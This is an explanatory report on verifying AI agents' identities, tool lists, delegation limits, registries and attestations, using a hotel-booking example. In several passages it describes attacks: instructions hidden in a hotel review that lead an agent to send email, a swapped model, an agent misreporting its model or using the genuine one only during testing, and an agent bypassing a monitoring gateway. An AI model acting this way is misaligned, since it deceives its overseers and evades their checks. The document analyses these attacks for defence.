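Suppose E certifies the booking agent on Monday with two tools. Version 2.1 of hotel_search may read prices, and version 1.4 of hotel_book may make bookings of up to $500. The hash of this list begins with 7c1e. On Wednesday the agent installs send_email from a plugin marketplace, and the hash of the three-tool list begins with e94b. When the agent next requests the payment login, only to pay for a room as it did on Tuesday, every signature is still valid, but the verifier refuses because the hashes differ. Someone at E must either remove the email tool or approve the new list and issue a new certificate.

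Under Zhou's formal rule, access stays denied once the list changes. The published procedure is weaker because it checks only the current list. An agent that installed the email tool, used it and deleted it before its next request would pass. To prevent this, E would have to check every tool call, including calls that need no protected login.

Replacing a tool's code also changes the hash, even if the name and version stay the same. This catches an attacker who swaps hotel_book for a malicious copy, but it also stops the agent after every legitimate bug fix. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools that each change weekly would need about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking under 100 microseconds. The computing time hardly matters, but the design also requires a person or organisation to approve each change, and ten approvals a week per agent could easily become a formality.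 Zhou suggests accepting a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool, and using short-lived certificates that renew automatically, but both save work mainly by letting through code that nobody at E has reviewed.

### Limits on sub-agents

An agent may certify a sub-agent, but it can't give the sub-agent wider limits than its own. In Zhou's scheme, four conditions must hold between a parent and its child:

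- The child may use only logins that are no more sensitive than those the parent may use.
- The child may create strictly fewer further levels of sub-agents.
- The child's permitted models are a subset of the parent's.
- The child's maximum request rate is no higher than the parent's.

If E's booking agent may have two levels of agents below it and make 60 requests a minute, it could certify a search agent with one level below it and 30 requests a minute. The search agent could then certify a helper with no levels below it, which couldn't certify anyone. A certificate that gave the helper 90 requests a minute would fail the first phase of the check. Agents also can't certify people or companies, so authority always flows from humans to agents.

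The conditions don't cover the tool list. A booking agent with no email tool could certify a sub-agent that has one, and the sub-agent would pass all four phases. Allowing this is practical, since an agent often delegates a task because it lacks the right tool. E could close the gap by listing the tools that any sub-agent may have, much as the certificate already does for models. The request limits have the same weakness as the $500 spending limit, because they apply to each sub-agent separately. The published procedure checks only whether the requesting agent's own certificate has been revoked, so if E revoked the booking agent's certificate, its sub-agents would keep their access until E revoked theirs too.

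### Twelve attacks on paper and seven in practice

The evidence for the certificates is uneven. Zhou tested the whole system, which combines the certificates with replay checks and a signed log of interactions, against 12 attack scenarios.

| Attack scenarios | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a tool; replacing a tool's code; forging a certificate for another model; giving a sub-agent too much authority; altering the log; disputing who did what; pooling permissions; forging a chain; delegating too deeply | Unit tests, which run small pieces of the code on prepared inputs | All nine tests passed |
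| Planting false information in a tool's output; planting instructions that persist from one agent to the next | Recorded attacks on an NVIDIA research assistant | The log would let an investigator trace both afterwards, but the system doesn't prevent them |
| Hiding a phishing link in an agent's output | Comparison with a replay | Detectable afterwards |

Zhou acknowledges that the unit tests show only that the software rejects the attacks it was written to reject, not that it would resist a real attacker.

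The stronger evidence comes from seven separate attacks that Zhou ran end to end on a working research assistant made up of five agents that called Claude models. The certificate checks caught five of them: a new tool, a different model, a sub-agent with no valid certificate, a tool with altered code, and a chain of sub-agents that was too long. The log exposed an attempt to alter it. Replay caught the remaining attack, in which an agent with a valid certificate passed on text the attacker had written.

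The model swap was easy to detect by comparing names, because the certificate listed Claude Sonnet 4 while the agent was using Claude Haiku 4.5. If an agent used one model and reported another, only replay or hardware evidence could expose it.

The system raised no false alarms in 90 ordinary runs with 630 tool calls, though the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 3.3% of runs. Verifying a certificate in the basic version took about 97 microseconds on an Apple M2 chip. All the checks and logging added about 10 milliseconds to a one-minute run, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Zhou also reports that neither OAuth nor OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, detected any of the seven attacks. This is a weak comparison, since neither was designed to check an agent's tools.

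### Showing only part of the list

In the basic version, the verifier needs the entire tool list to calculate the hash. This is fine inside E, but E may not want the hotel or a competitor to see how its agent works. Selective disclosure would let the agent prove one property of its certificate without revealing the rest.

Zhou uses BBS+, a signature scheme in which the issuer signs many separate values at once:

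*m* = (identifier, public key, model, tool 1, …, tool *n*, limits, repeatability, dates)

The agent can use that single signature to prove that a trusted issuer signed the full set, that the values it reveals belong to the set, and that the hidden values meet some condition. For example, the agent could reveal hotel_book and prove that its model is on the hotel's approved list, without revealing the model or its other tools. The proof also covers the hash of the current tools, so it should fail if the tool list has changed.

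In a test where the agent revealed six of 16 values, the proof took 14.7 milliseconds to generate and 13.8 milliseconds to verify. That is about 142 times as long as the basic check, but still short compared with a typical tool call, which takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. E could use the basic version internally and the private one with outsiders.

Proving that an agent lacks a tool is harder than proving that it has one. Zhou's examples concern things an agent has, such as a valid tool list or a high enough trust level. The hotel may care more that no tool on the hidden list can send email. The certificate gives each tool's name, version, code hash and permissions, but these might not make it obvious that a tool called "guest_helper" can send email. The issuer could sign an extra statement, such as "no outgoing messages", which the agent could reveal without revealing the list, but the hotel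 would then be relying on the issuer to have understood every tool.

A2A hides details more crudely. *Agent Discovery*, part of the protocol's documentation, recommends keeping sensitive information off the public card and giving a fuller card only to callers who log in. This controls who sees the details but gives no one else proof about them. The two approaches can be combined, since Zhou's certificate fits in the card's optional extensions field.

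### What a matching hash can miss

If E has a tool's source code, it can hash that code. For a closed tool, such as a vendor's payment service, E can hash only the public description (the name, the version and the format of requests and replies). The vendor could change the service to copy card numbers without changing the description or its hash. Open-source tools have a similar problem when they run on someone else's server, because the server may not be running the published code that E hashed.

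Zhou answers that replay would reveal a change that affects behaviour. For many tools, replay gives weak evidence. A hotel search returns different prices an hour later even if the tool hasn't changed, and a payment service that secretly copies card numbers could return the same replies as before. Zhou also cites ETDI, a proposal for tool makers to sign their MCP tool definitions and never alter a released version. This protects the description better than the service behind it. Hardware attestation would be stronger, if the vendor agreed to provide it, because it would cover the running code.

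The comparison also depends on an accurate report of the current tools. In the private version, the agent calculates the current hash itself, so a compromised agent could submit Monday's list on Wednesday. E can avoid relying on the agent by sending all the agent's tool calls through a gateway, a separate program that refuses anything not on the certified list. Zhou built a small gateway that added about 120 microseconds per call and caught both an unlisted tool and a tool with altered code. But a gateway can't stop actions that bypass it, such as an email the agent might send directly if its machine has an open internet connection.

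The hotel would also have to trust E to run the gateway properly. Zhou assumes that the people and companies who certify agents are honest, so the certificate can protect the hotel from a change that E hasn't noticed, but not from E itself. To convince a hotel that distrusts E, E could run the gateway inside an enclave, whose signed report would show which gateway software was running. E would also have to show that the agent could not bypass the gateway.

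Even an accurate list may not reveal much about what the agent will do. A tool for running code is a single entry, but an agent with that tool and an internet connection could write its own email program without changing the list. Zhou distinguishes such open-ended tools from bounded ones, such as a tool that only reads files, and suggests that E either monitor what the code does or run it in a sandbox with no outside connection. The sandbox limits both the damage the agent can do and its usefulness. Zhou argues that fully verifying an open-ended agent takes at least as much computing as the original task, so at most half the total would go to useful work.

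Bounded tools can also be misused. An attacker who hides instructions in a hotel review could make the agent send email with a tool that E has properly certified, and the hashes would still match. The manifest's permissions can reduce the harm if they are narrow and something outside the model enforces them. For example, "may email only the guest named on the booking" would stop the agent from sending a passport number to a stranger, whereas "may send email" would allow it.

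## Names and registries for agents

To check the signature on a manifest or a token, the hotel needs the signer's current public key and a way to find out if someone has stolen the matching private key. A registry can help with both. It is a service that records agents' names, keys and responsible parties, and answers queries about them. An agent in a registry keeps its name when its keys change, and anyone who has the name can look up the current key. If a key leaks, the registry can publish a revocation, which declares a credential invalid before it expires.

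E could do some of this alone by listing its keys on its own website, as in Web Bot Auth. But E could then swap a key without leaving a public record, and the hotel would have nowhere to look if E took the website down.

### One agent in the Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties agents' names to internet domains. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, proposed the first version as a universal directory for finding agents. Narajala, Courtney and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, describe a second version that concentrates on proving who an agent is. Both are Internet-Drafts. If E registered version 1.4.0 of its booking agent, the process would go roughly like this:

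1. E asks a Registration Authority, the organisation that handles registrations, for the name "ans://v1.4.0.booking.e-travel.example".
2. The authority checks that E controls the domain, using ACME, the automated procedure through which many websites get their certificates. Typically, the authority picks a random string and E has to publish it at the domain.
3. E receives two certificates. A public certificate authority issues an ordinary website certificate for the agent's address. A private certificate authority issues an identity certificate for the agent's full name, including the version number.
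4. The Registration Authority records the registration in a public log that, like Sigstore's Rekor, allows only additions.

When the agent contacts the hotel, the hotel's software looks up the name and asks the agent to prove that it holds the key in its certificate. The draft *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* lets the hotel choose among three levels of checking. At the Bronze level, the software checks only the certificates. Silver adds a check using DANE, a standard under which E publishes a hash of its certificate in its signed domain records. If a careless certificate authority gave an impostor a certificate for E's domain, that certificate's hash would not match the published one. At the Gold level, the software also checks the public log.

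Each identity certificate covers one version, so E needs a new name and certificate when it releases version 1.5.0, and the log gains another entry. The hotel could accept any version from E's domain or insist on one it has tested. However, E chooses the version numbers and could rewrite the agent's instructions without changing the number. The designers intend ANS to detect whether an agent's code has changed, according to Biometric Update's *Linux Foundation unveils DNS-based identity standard for AI agents*. The log can help with that only if someone measures the running code and compares the result with the log entry.

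Suppose a thief copies the private key for version 1.5.0. E reports the theft, and the authority revokes the registration and logs the revocation. A hotel that checks the log will refuse the thief, but one that checks only certificates may go on accepting the stolen key until the certificate expires or the hotel's software fetches a list of revoked certificates. The log could also help in a later dispute by showing whether a booking came before or after the revocation.

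### How a tamper-evident log works

In *AI Agents Could Get Verified Identities, Courtesy of DNS*, Rudra (2026) describes the ANS log as one that nobody can edit. But whoever runs a log can edit its database. A tamper-evident log only makes such edits detectable.

Most of these logs use a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. In a log with eight entries, the operator hashes each entry to get L1 to L8, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. This gives four hashes, and repeating the step gives two, then a single hash called the root, which the operator signs and publishes.

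If E's registration is the third entry, the operator can prove that it is in the log by sending the hotel three hashes: L4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The hotel hashes E's entry to get L3 and then calculates:

A = H(L3 ‖ L4)

B = H(hash of entries 1–2 ‖ A)

root = H(B ‖ hash of entries 5–8)

If the result equals the signed root, E's entry is in the log. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes.

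If the operator later altered E's entry, L3 would change, and so would A, B and the root. Anyone who had saved the old signed root could show that the operator had rewritten the log. As the log grows, the operator can supply a short proof that the new tree starts with the same entries as the old one. Web browsers have used logs like this for years to expose certificates that authorities issued by mistake.

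A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to E and the other to the hotel. Each log would pass every check, and nobody would notice until someone compared the two roots, so these systems need independent monitors. The log also accepts fraudulent registrations as readily as genuine ones, so an attacker who took over E's domain for ten minutes could register a false booking agent. E could find the entry afterwards, but only if it was watching the log for its own domain.

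### Who runs ANS and who uses it

GoDaddy, which sells domain names, developed ANS, according to Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Backs Open DNS-Based AI Agent Identity*. Its backers include Cisco, Cloudflare and Salesforce. On 23 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced plans to launch ANS as an open standard. A technical steering committee now guides the project.

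There is little evidence of use. In November 2026, the Agent Name Service home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still described the project's specifications as drafts under active development. Developers can run a registration authority and a log on their own computers and add the checks to their software, but the page gives no figures for registered agents. In mid-June, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, recorded two stars (bookmarks by other users) and two copies for GoDaddy's reference code. The code was then only about five weeks old and the Linux Foundation had not yet made its announcement, so these counts are weak evidence of use since then.

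Other projects, like ANS, build on the domain name system. In May the Linux Foundation (2026) launched DNS-AID, a project for finding agents. Nemethi (2026), in *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)*, proposes a simpler record that E would publish at "_agent.e-travel.example", giving the agent's address and the protocol it uses. These projects overlap, and a hotel might have to support several.

### Testing an agent before vouching for it

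An ANS registration shows that E controls a domain, but it does not test the agent. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds such tests. It uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which their owners create and control without a central registry. E generates two pairs of keys and records the agent's DID on a blockchain, a shared database that many computers maintain. The agent signs with an operational key, and E keeps an administrative key. If the operational key leaks, E can use the administrative key to replace it and keep the same DID.

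Anyone can create a DID, so the agent also needs credentials from issuers that the hotel trusts. Before signing, an issuer runs these checks:

- It confirms who created the agent, for example through a DID on a website whose domain it has verified, and gets a signed statement from the creator.
- It sends the agent a new prompt and looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the claimed model leaves in its text.
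- It sends test queries to each tool the agent claims to have.
- It runs standard benchmarks and records the scores.
- If the agent claims to meet legal rules, such as those on personal data, a suitably qualified issuer checks the claim.

The watermark test works only if the model's provider adds a watermark and publishes a way to detect it. As with replay, E could also pass by using the genuine model only during the test, and the credential would remain valid afterwards.

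Because credentials go out of date, Xu and colleagues add two checks when agents meet. In the first, the agent receives a small task with a time limit, such as summarising a new text, finding today's date and hashing the text. In the second, both agents hash their record of the conversation and compare the results, which reveals whether one of them has lost part of it. Neither check identifies the model, and an agent could pass the first by secretly asking another agent for help.

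Xu and colleagues prove that an attacker has a negligible chance of deceiving an honest verifier, but the proof assumes that issuers do their job correctly. The proof also defines readiness by what an outsider can observe, so an agent that convincingly imitates a tool counts as ready. The paper's subtitle calls the system "trustless". That word describes the DID better than the credentials, because every verifier must keep a list of issuers it trusts.

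Xu and colleagues have tried the system only on an Ethereum test network. Checks took seconds, and the blockchain fees would have been under a dollar. E could afford that for its main booking agent, but registering 10,000 short-lived sub-agents separately would cost $1,000 even at ten cents each.

### One identity per device

Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, objects to using domains as permanent names. E only rents e-travel.example, so if it stops paying, someone else can buy the domain and take over the name and any trust attached to it. Drake would instead give each agent a permanent identifier made of 20 random consonants, such as "id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg". The format leaves out vowels and digits so that no identifier can spell a word or resemble a lucky number. Otherwise, people would be tempted to register thousands and sell the best. Agents can also have readable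 nicknames, but those are not permanent.

The system is modelled on how internet domain names are managed. A governance authority sets the rules and accredits the other organisations. A single registry operator keeps the master database, and competing registrars enrol agents and issue them access tokens. An agent can move to another registrar and keep its identifier.

Drake's main aim is to stop one person from creating thousands of false identities. At the top level, each identity needs its own physical security chip or security key, so a spammer who wants 1,000 such identities needs 1,000 devices. The registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for the device, confirms that the agent controls it, and checks the registry for any other identity that has ever used it. The registry never frees a device for another identity, even after the agent using it retires, so a spammer cannot escape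 a bad reputation by enrolling the same chip again.

There are five tiers in all:

| Tier | What holds the agent's key | Does each identity need its own physical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A security chip built into a computer | Yes |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security key | Yes |
| Enclave | A protected area of a processor | Not necessarily |
| Virtual | A key service or simulated chip from a cloud company | No |
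| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

The declared tier lets agents without special hardware take part, but a thief who copies the software key can impersonate the agent. An agent can move up from this tier by adding a hardware key. The registry then permanently disables the software key so that it cannot serve as a back door.

Only the agent's keyholder can end an identity in this system. The governance authority can withdraw a registrar's accreditation and declare a type of chip untrustworthy, but it cannot revoke an individual agent. Drake treats identity as a lasting record and leaves judgements about behaviour to relying parties and reputation services. This protects agents from a hostile registry, but it also means the registry cannot revoke an agent that is running a scam, even if a hotel asks it to.

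The registry may not help the hotel find the responsible company either. In Drake's October version, the central record must not contain the operator's contact details, although a registrar may keep them separately. The system also accepts agents with no human operator. It is therefore more useful for recognising an agent the hotel has dealt with before than for finding out whom to call about it.

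Drake's design is an individual draft, and the authority that would govern it does not yet exist. According to the May version, 1id.com, the project's own registrar, had just over 20 test identities. The company behind 1id.com also ran the two services that accepted them.

### Pseudonyms and agent profiles

Participants at a workshop in August 2026 instead wanted a shop to be able to trace a harmful agent to a person without learning who every customer is. The Center for AI Safety and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, hosted the workshop, and Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the resulting proposal.

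An agent first registers with a third-party registry, which links it to its principal, a person or a company. The agent then receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, or PPID. In login systems, "pairwise" means that each service sees a different identifier for the same account. Hadfield and colleagues do not specify how a registry should produce PPIDs, but the OpenID Connect login standard suggests a method that would work:

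PPID = H(shop's domain ‖ account number ‖ secret value)

An agent always gets the same PPID at a given shop, so the shop can recognise a returning customer. A second shop, with a different domain, sees an unrelated PPID. Without the secret value, the two shops cannot tell from the PPIDs alone that they have the same customer. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a number plate, although a car shows the same plate everywhere.

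The registry also holds an agent profile with further information:

- **Bill of materials:** the agent's models, the tests that someone has run on the models or the agent, and the company that provides the agent.
- **Principal:** the person or company the agent ultimately acts for.
- **Authorisation:** what the agent may do, and who approved it.
- **Other details:** anything else relevant to the setting, such as a short description of what the agent is trying to achieve.

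The bill of materials could list much of the deployment chain in one place, from L's model to D's agent, but the proposal does not specify who would check it.

Relying parties would choose how much identity information to request. A public website could ignore identity. A shop might only confirm that the PPID exists, while a bank could ask for the agent's authorisation or the identity of its principal before moving a large sum. The agent may be able to decide who sees its profile, but the bank can refuse to deal with an agent that withholds it.

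Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start with existing and proposed standards, without a new law or government body. The proposal is still an outline, with no data format or test results.

### Copies, forks and merges

Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system to track an agent's ancestry when someone copies it, splits it into different versions or merges it with another agent. They also want it to work both for agents that last 20 milliseconds and for agents that last 20 years. They do not say when two agents should share a name.

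One reasonable rule would be to give agents the same name if the same deployer answers for them and they run the same approved configuration. Each running copy would also have its own instance identifier. The name would tell the hotel whom to call, and the instance identifier would show which copy made a booking. The rule would work like this:

| What happens | Agent's name | Instance identifiers | Reason |
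|---|---|---|---|
| E starts 500 identical copies on a busy day | Same | 500 new ones | They share any fault, but each makes its own bookings |
| E releases a new version | Same, with a new version number | New | Old test results may no longer apply |
| E copies an agent in mid-conversation and both copies continue | Same | One for each branch, with links to the original | Both remember F's permission to pay, but F gave it once |
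| G copies E's agent and runs it | New, under G's domain | New | G can switch it off and E cannot |
| E merges two agents that serve different customers | Same if the configuration is unchanged, otherwise a new version | New, with links to both | One customer's permission must not pay for the other's room |

ANS names include a version number, so they suit the first two cases. To distinguish the 500 copies, E could sign the instance identifiers itself and register only the agent's name. This would also avoid a registry entry for every 20-millisecond sub-agent.

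Drake's identities are tied to keys instead of configurations. E could attach many devices to one identity to increase capacity, or give each device its own. An unauthorised copy could not use a key locked inside E's chip.

AgentDID's conversation check helps only partly, because both branches have the same record immediately after a split and would both pass. A branch fails the check only once its record differs from the verifier's.

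The third case carries the most financial risk, because each branch could spend F's $500, just as two sub-agents could. A link to the common ancestor would at least let a payment service detect the duplicate spending.

### Would a registry become a surveillance system?

A registry that can trace any agent to a person could also reveal what that person does. In a talk at the same workshop, the founder of SpruceID, which sells digital identity systems, described two ways this could happen. According to SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?*, a single platform could hold the whole record of agents, owners and actions, which would attract governments and make users dependent on it. Alternatively, every agent could carry its owner's identity everywhere, so the owner could be tracked at each service the agent used.

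Supporters of registries reply that pseudonyms and data escrow can prevent both. In an escrow, a neutral third party holds sensitive records and releases them only under set conditions, such as a court order. SpruceID suggests giving this role to "identity trusts", which could be banks or other regulated organisations.

Suppose F's agent buys a $320 gift card from an online shop. The shop asks for a PPID because thieves often use gift cards to turn stolen card numbers into cash. Two weeks later, the owner of the payment card reports that someone stole its number.

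| Party | What it learns at the time of purchase | What it learns after a court order |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | A PPID, confirmation that it is registered, and a $500 spending limit | F's name, if the court passes it on |
| The registry | That this shop asked about this PPID, and when | Possibly that the PPID is under investigation |
| The escrow holder | Nothing new. It already holds the link between the PPID and F | Which link the court wants |
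| The court | Nothing | F's name, what F had authorised, and the shop's record of the order |
| A second shop | Nothing. It would see a different PPID | Nothing |

The arrangement would protect honest customers fairly well, since the shop could sell thousands of gift cards without learning who sent the agents. The court would learn who registered the agent, but not necessarily who stole the card number. F might be the thief, or someone might have taken over F's account.

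The two shops could also match their records despite the different PPIDs if F's agent used the same payment card or email address at both. The registry is a greater concern, because if every shop queries it before every sale, it can build up a record of where F's agent shops. The agent could avoid this by carrying a signed statement from the registry that its PPID is valid, so that the shop would not need to query the registry. But then a revocation would not take effect at the shop until the statement expired.

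Drake's design has the same difficulty. Although the May version states that the registrar does not know whom the agent talks to, the registrar learns this whenever it issues a token, because each token must name the service it is for. Registrars must delete most of these records within 24 hours, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Pseudonyms also prevent shops from recognising an agent that another shop has banned for fraud, because each shop sees a different PPID. In the May version, Drake deliberately made agents recognisable everywhere, arguing that people's reasons for anonymity, such as free speech and dignity, do not apply to machines. That argument is weak for personal agents, because a record of everything F's agent booked is largely a record of where F went.

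Escrow mostly moves the sensitive records to another organisation, which hackers can also attack. Splitting each record between two holders, so that neither could read it alone, would reduce that risk. Requiring a court order protects F only if the courts are independent. Under an authoritarian government, an order might cover every agent that visited a banned website. Court orders are also slow, and the shop, the escrow holder and F may be in three different countries. Someone therefore has to be able to stop a harmful agent without waiting for a court, and they could also cut off a lawful business by mistake or under political pressure.

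### Concentration and exclusion

Competition between registries could limit their power, but it can also help fraudsters, who can choose whichever registry checks least. SpruceID's proposal would let an agent combine credentials from several issuers. Drake also objects that with five independent registries, one chip could get an identity from each, and an agent banned under one could return under the next. The May version still allowed several registry operators and let companies run their own namespaces. The October version permits only one operator, with competition among registrars, and relies on backup copies of the database so another organisation can take over if the operator fails or misbehaves. Preventing duplicate identities seems to require some shared index, and whoever controls it will have considerable power.

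The Linux Foundation says ANS avoids centralised control because it builds on the domain name system, according to Biometric Update. The domain system does spread control among many companies, but relying parties also have to accept the private authority that issues the identity certificates, and E can lose its name if its domain company suspends it. Competitors could also watch the public log to see when E releases each new version.

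Small users face different barriers. Most people do not own a domain, so F would probably get an ANS name for a personal agent under a large platform's domain and could lose it if the platform closed the account. Drake's system does not require a domain, and basic registration is free, but the lowest tier would be of little use if important services refused it. The May version gives the example of a financial service that accepts only the top two tiers. An agent on rented cloud servers would usually not qualify for those tiers unless its owner added a physical security key.

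Hadfield and colleagues would leave room for agents with no ID, just as people need ID to open a bank account but not to pay cash. SpruceID sees no reason for an agent to identify its owner when it reads a public website. But if checking is optional, each site's operator decides which agents to accept, and refusing every unregistered agent may be easier than working out which ones are harmless. Some people might also be unable to register an agent even if they own the right hardware. Under Drake's rules, the registry never releases a security chip, so someone who bought a second-hand computer could not register a new agent with its chip if the previous owner had already used it.

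## What each kind of attestor can vouch for

A hotel that looks up E's booking agent in a registry might find a company name, a model, a list of tools and the result of a safety audit, each with a valid signature. The signatures show who made each statement, but not whether that attestor had a way to know if it was true. An auditor who visited E in July can't know which tools the agent has in December, and a registry that checked E's domain may have copied the model's name from a form that E filled in.

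Several designers have proposed trust classes, which are labels that show what kind of attestor vouches for a claim and what that attestor could check. There is no agreed set, so the comparison below is based on the proposals and tests described so far rather than on a standard.

### Six attestors

The agent itself is the easiest attestor to ask but usually the least useful. It can see its conversation, its instructions and the tools its software offers. It has to rely on what it is told for everything else, even the name of its own model, since a host can instruct a model to give a different name. An agent can't pay a fine or lose a licence, so it has nothing at stake. Its tools can also change, so what it reports about them may be out of date a minute later.

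The deployer, E, knows far more because it chose the agent's settings, keeps its logs and can watch it work. E is therefore the source of most of what the hotel wants to know, but it relies on C for the model and on outside vendors for any closed tools. If the hotel can find E, E could be sued or lose customers over a false statement, whereas a shell company registered last week has little to lose. E's statements go out of date whenever someone changes the agent without updating them.

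A model provider such as L can vouch for how it trained and tested the original weights. Unless it also hosts the model, it sees none of the agent's traffic and has to trust others not to alter the weights. If it vouches falsely, L risks its reputation and its larger customers, but the hotel has no contract with it. A hash of the weights stays valid indefinitely, but test results become outdated because researchers keep finding new ways to manipulate unchanged models.

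A registry can check that E controls a domain and perhaps that E is a registered company. It generally relies on E's own description of what the agent is and does. A careless registry could lose its accreditation or its business. Its checks were accurate when it made them, but domains change hands and officers leave. A revocation protects the hotel only if someone reports the problem and the hotel's software checks for revocations.

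An outside auditor sees only what the audited company allows, and must trust that the records are complete and that the model it tested is the one in use. A careless audit would hurt its reputation, but it may also want the company to invite it back, which is a reason to be lenient. Its findings can go out of date as soon as testing ends.

Attested hardware vouches for the least of any attestor, but its evidence is the freshest because the hotel can request a new measurement of the loaded software at each booking. The hotel still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and know which hashes to expect. A flaw could reduce the manufacturer's sales and cast doubt on every chip of that type. Even a new measurement doesn't cover instructions that reach the agent after its software loads.

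| Claim | Agent | Deployer | Model provider | Registry | Auditor | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | Repeats a name | Knows, but may lie | Knows only its own customers | Best placed, if it checks company records | Can check papers at a date | Nothing |
| Model | May not know | Knows what it ordered | Knows the original, and what runs if it is also the host | Repeats the deployer's entry | Can test samples | Best placed, if it measures the weights |
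| Tools | Lists what it sees | Best placed, except for closed tools | Sees descriptions only if it is the host | Repeats the deployer's entry | Can inspect them at a date | Covers tool code inside the enclave |
| Safety testing | Nothing useful | Its own tests of the finished agent | Its own tests of the original model | May record that an audit took place | Best placed, for the version it tested | Can match running code to a tested hash |
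| Current behaviour | Its own account | Best placed, through its logs | Sees requests and replies if it is the host | Only complaints and revocations | Nothing after the audit | Shows which code runs, not what it will do |

An attestor the hotel can rely on is hardest to find for the last row. The deployer can best see what the agent is doing, but it also has the strongest reason to hide a problem.

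The hotel can sometimes avoid the question by checking the work instead. Chan and colleagues give the example of a customer who doesn't know how reliable a programming agent is but can test the code it delivers. Similarly, if the hotel takes payment in advance, it might not care much which model made the booking.

### Published attempts at grading

Pidlisnyi (2026), in *Agent Passport System (APS)*, grades individual claims by where they come from. It is an individual Internet-Draft with published software, and it has four tiers:

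| Tier | What it requires | Example at the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The receiving system recorded the signal itself | The network address the agent connected from |
| Infrastructure-attested | A gateway or runtime system signed a claim about the agent's surroundings | A statement that the agent runs in a sandbox |
| Provider-attested | An outside provider confirmed a relationship | A cloud company's confirmation that E has an account |
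| Self-declared | The agent made the claim | "I am E's booking agent" |

Each claim also has a verification status, recorded separately from its source because anyone can type a cloud company's name into a file. If the hotel receives the cloud company's confirmation but never checks the signature, the claim stays "declared". The record also includes an expiry time and a label for how long the fact is likely to stay true.

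The tiers are less good at separating attestors with different interests. A gateway that E controls and an enclave that E cannot alter both count as infrastructure, though a hotel that distrusts E should treat them very differently. No tier quite fits an auditor's findings. Pidlisnyi lets each deployment decide how much weight to give a claim.

*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), another individual draft, grades the whole agent. Its five layers cover who is acting (identity), whether they are allowed to (authorisation), who says so (attestation), what anyone can check independently (evidence), and whether to trust the agent in future (trust). For example, an agent's report that it ran a database query is an attestation, while a file's hash is evidence because anyone with the file can recompute it.

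That distinction is sound for files but weaker for logs. Sharif counts an agent's signed, linked records of its requests and replies as evidence, but the agent could have recorded something false. The links show only that nobody has altered the records since some known point. Sharif acknowledges that they do not show early records are genuine, and recommends regularly depositing the log's hashes with an outside witness.

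The trust layer uses five levels, each of which adds to the one below:

| Level | What it requires | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| L0, Unsigned | Nothing. Self-signed credentials normally stay here too | Development and testing |
| L1, Identified | A credential signed by an issuing authority | Low-stakes dealings |
| L2, Verified | The relying party has chosen to trust that authority | Ordinary business use |
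| L3, Scanned | The authority has verified where the code came from, and the agent has passed an automated security scan | Consumer services |
| L4, Audited | A qualified party has audited the agent's security by hand, and relying parties must check for revocation | Finance, healthcare and government |

A hotel would set a minimum level and refuse any agent below it. This is easy to program, but a single scale discards information. Even if an auditor has spent a month on E's agent, it is at L1, with agents nobody has examined, when the hotel has never heard of the authority that signed its credential. L2 also depends on the relying party, so the same agent can be L2 at one hotel and L1 at the next. Yet the draft's sample credential includes "L2" in the part the authority signs, and the authority cannot know whom each hotel trusts. The L4 criteria set no time limit on the audit.

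OIDC-A, a proposed set of token fields for agents, has an optional field called "agent_trust_level". Nagabhushanaradhya suggests six standard values for the type of agent but none for its trust level, and gives no criteria for assigning one. One issuer could therefore write "high" for an agent it had audited, and another for any agent whose owner had paid a fee.

Labels from earlier proposals measure other things. The Agent Name Service's Bronze, Silver and Gold levels describe how thoroughly the hotel checks, while Drake's five tiers describe what holds the agent's key. A hotel could check an agent at the Gold level, find its key in a "sovereign" security chip, and still have to class it as L1 under Sharif's scheme.

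It may be better not to compress all this into a grade. *AID-1* (Watts, 2026) proposes storing each claim with its source, whether anyone has verified it, who did so and when. Each hotel could then apply its own rules, such as accepting a deployer's word about tools but not about safety tests. If the software can't complete a required check, perhaps because a revocation service is offline, the result is "indeterminate", and the hotel must not treat that as permission. The draft is very new, and a small hotel would probably still want someone to turn the records into a yes or no.

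### Why attestations do not simply add up

Three signed statements that an agent is safe look stronger than one. How much stronger depends on whether the attestors made their own checks.

Suppose an auditor passes 95% of sound agents and mistakenly passes 20% of unsound ones. These numbers are only for illustration. The hotel starts with even odds that E's agent is sound. Among 200 such agents, 100 are sound and 95 of them pass, while 20 of the 100 unsound ones also pass. The chance that an agent with a pass is sound is therefore:

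95 / (95 + 20) ≈ 83%

If a second auditor with the same error rates does its own tests, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first auditor's, about 90 of the 100 sound agents pass both audits (0.95 × 0.95 × 100), but only four of the 100 unsound ones do (0.20 × 0.20 × 100). The hotel's confidence that an agent passing both audits is sound rises to about 96%.

If the second attestor just copies the result, the same 95 sound agents and 20 unsound ones end up with two passes, and confidence stays at 83% no matter how many more copies are added. A rule in Watts's draft would help here by treating a claim copied into a signed document as only the signer's assertion, unless the relying party verifies it with the original source.

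| What has happened | Chance that the agent is sound |
|---|---|
| No audit, even odds | 50% |
| One pass | 83% |
| Two independent passes | 96% |
| A pass and a copy of it | 83% |
| Two passes, where the second auditor copies half the time | 89% |
| One pass, after E could try up to five auditors and hide any failures | 60% |
| One pass, where only one agent in ten is sound to begin with | 35% |

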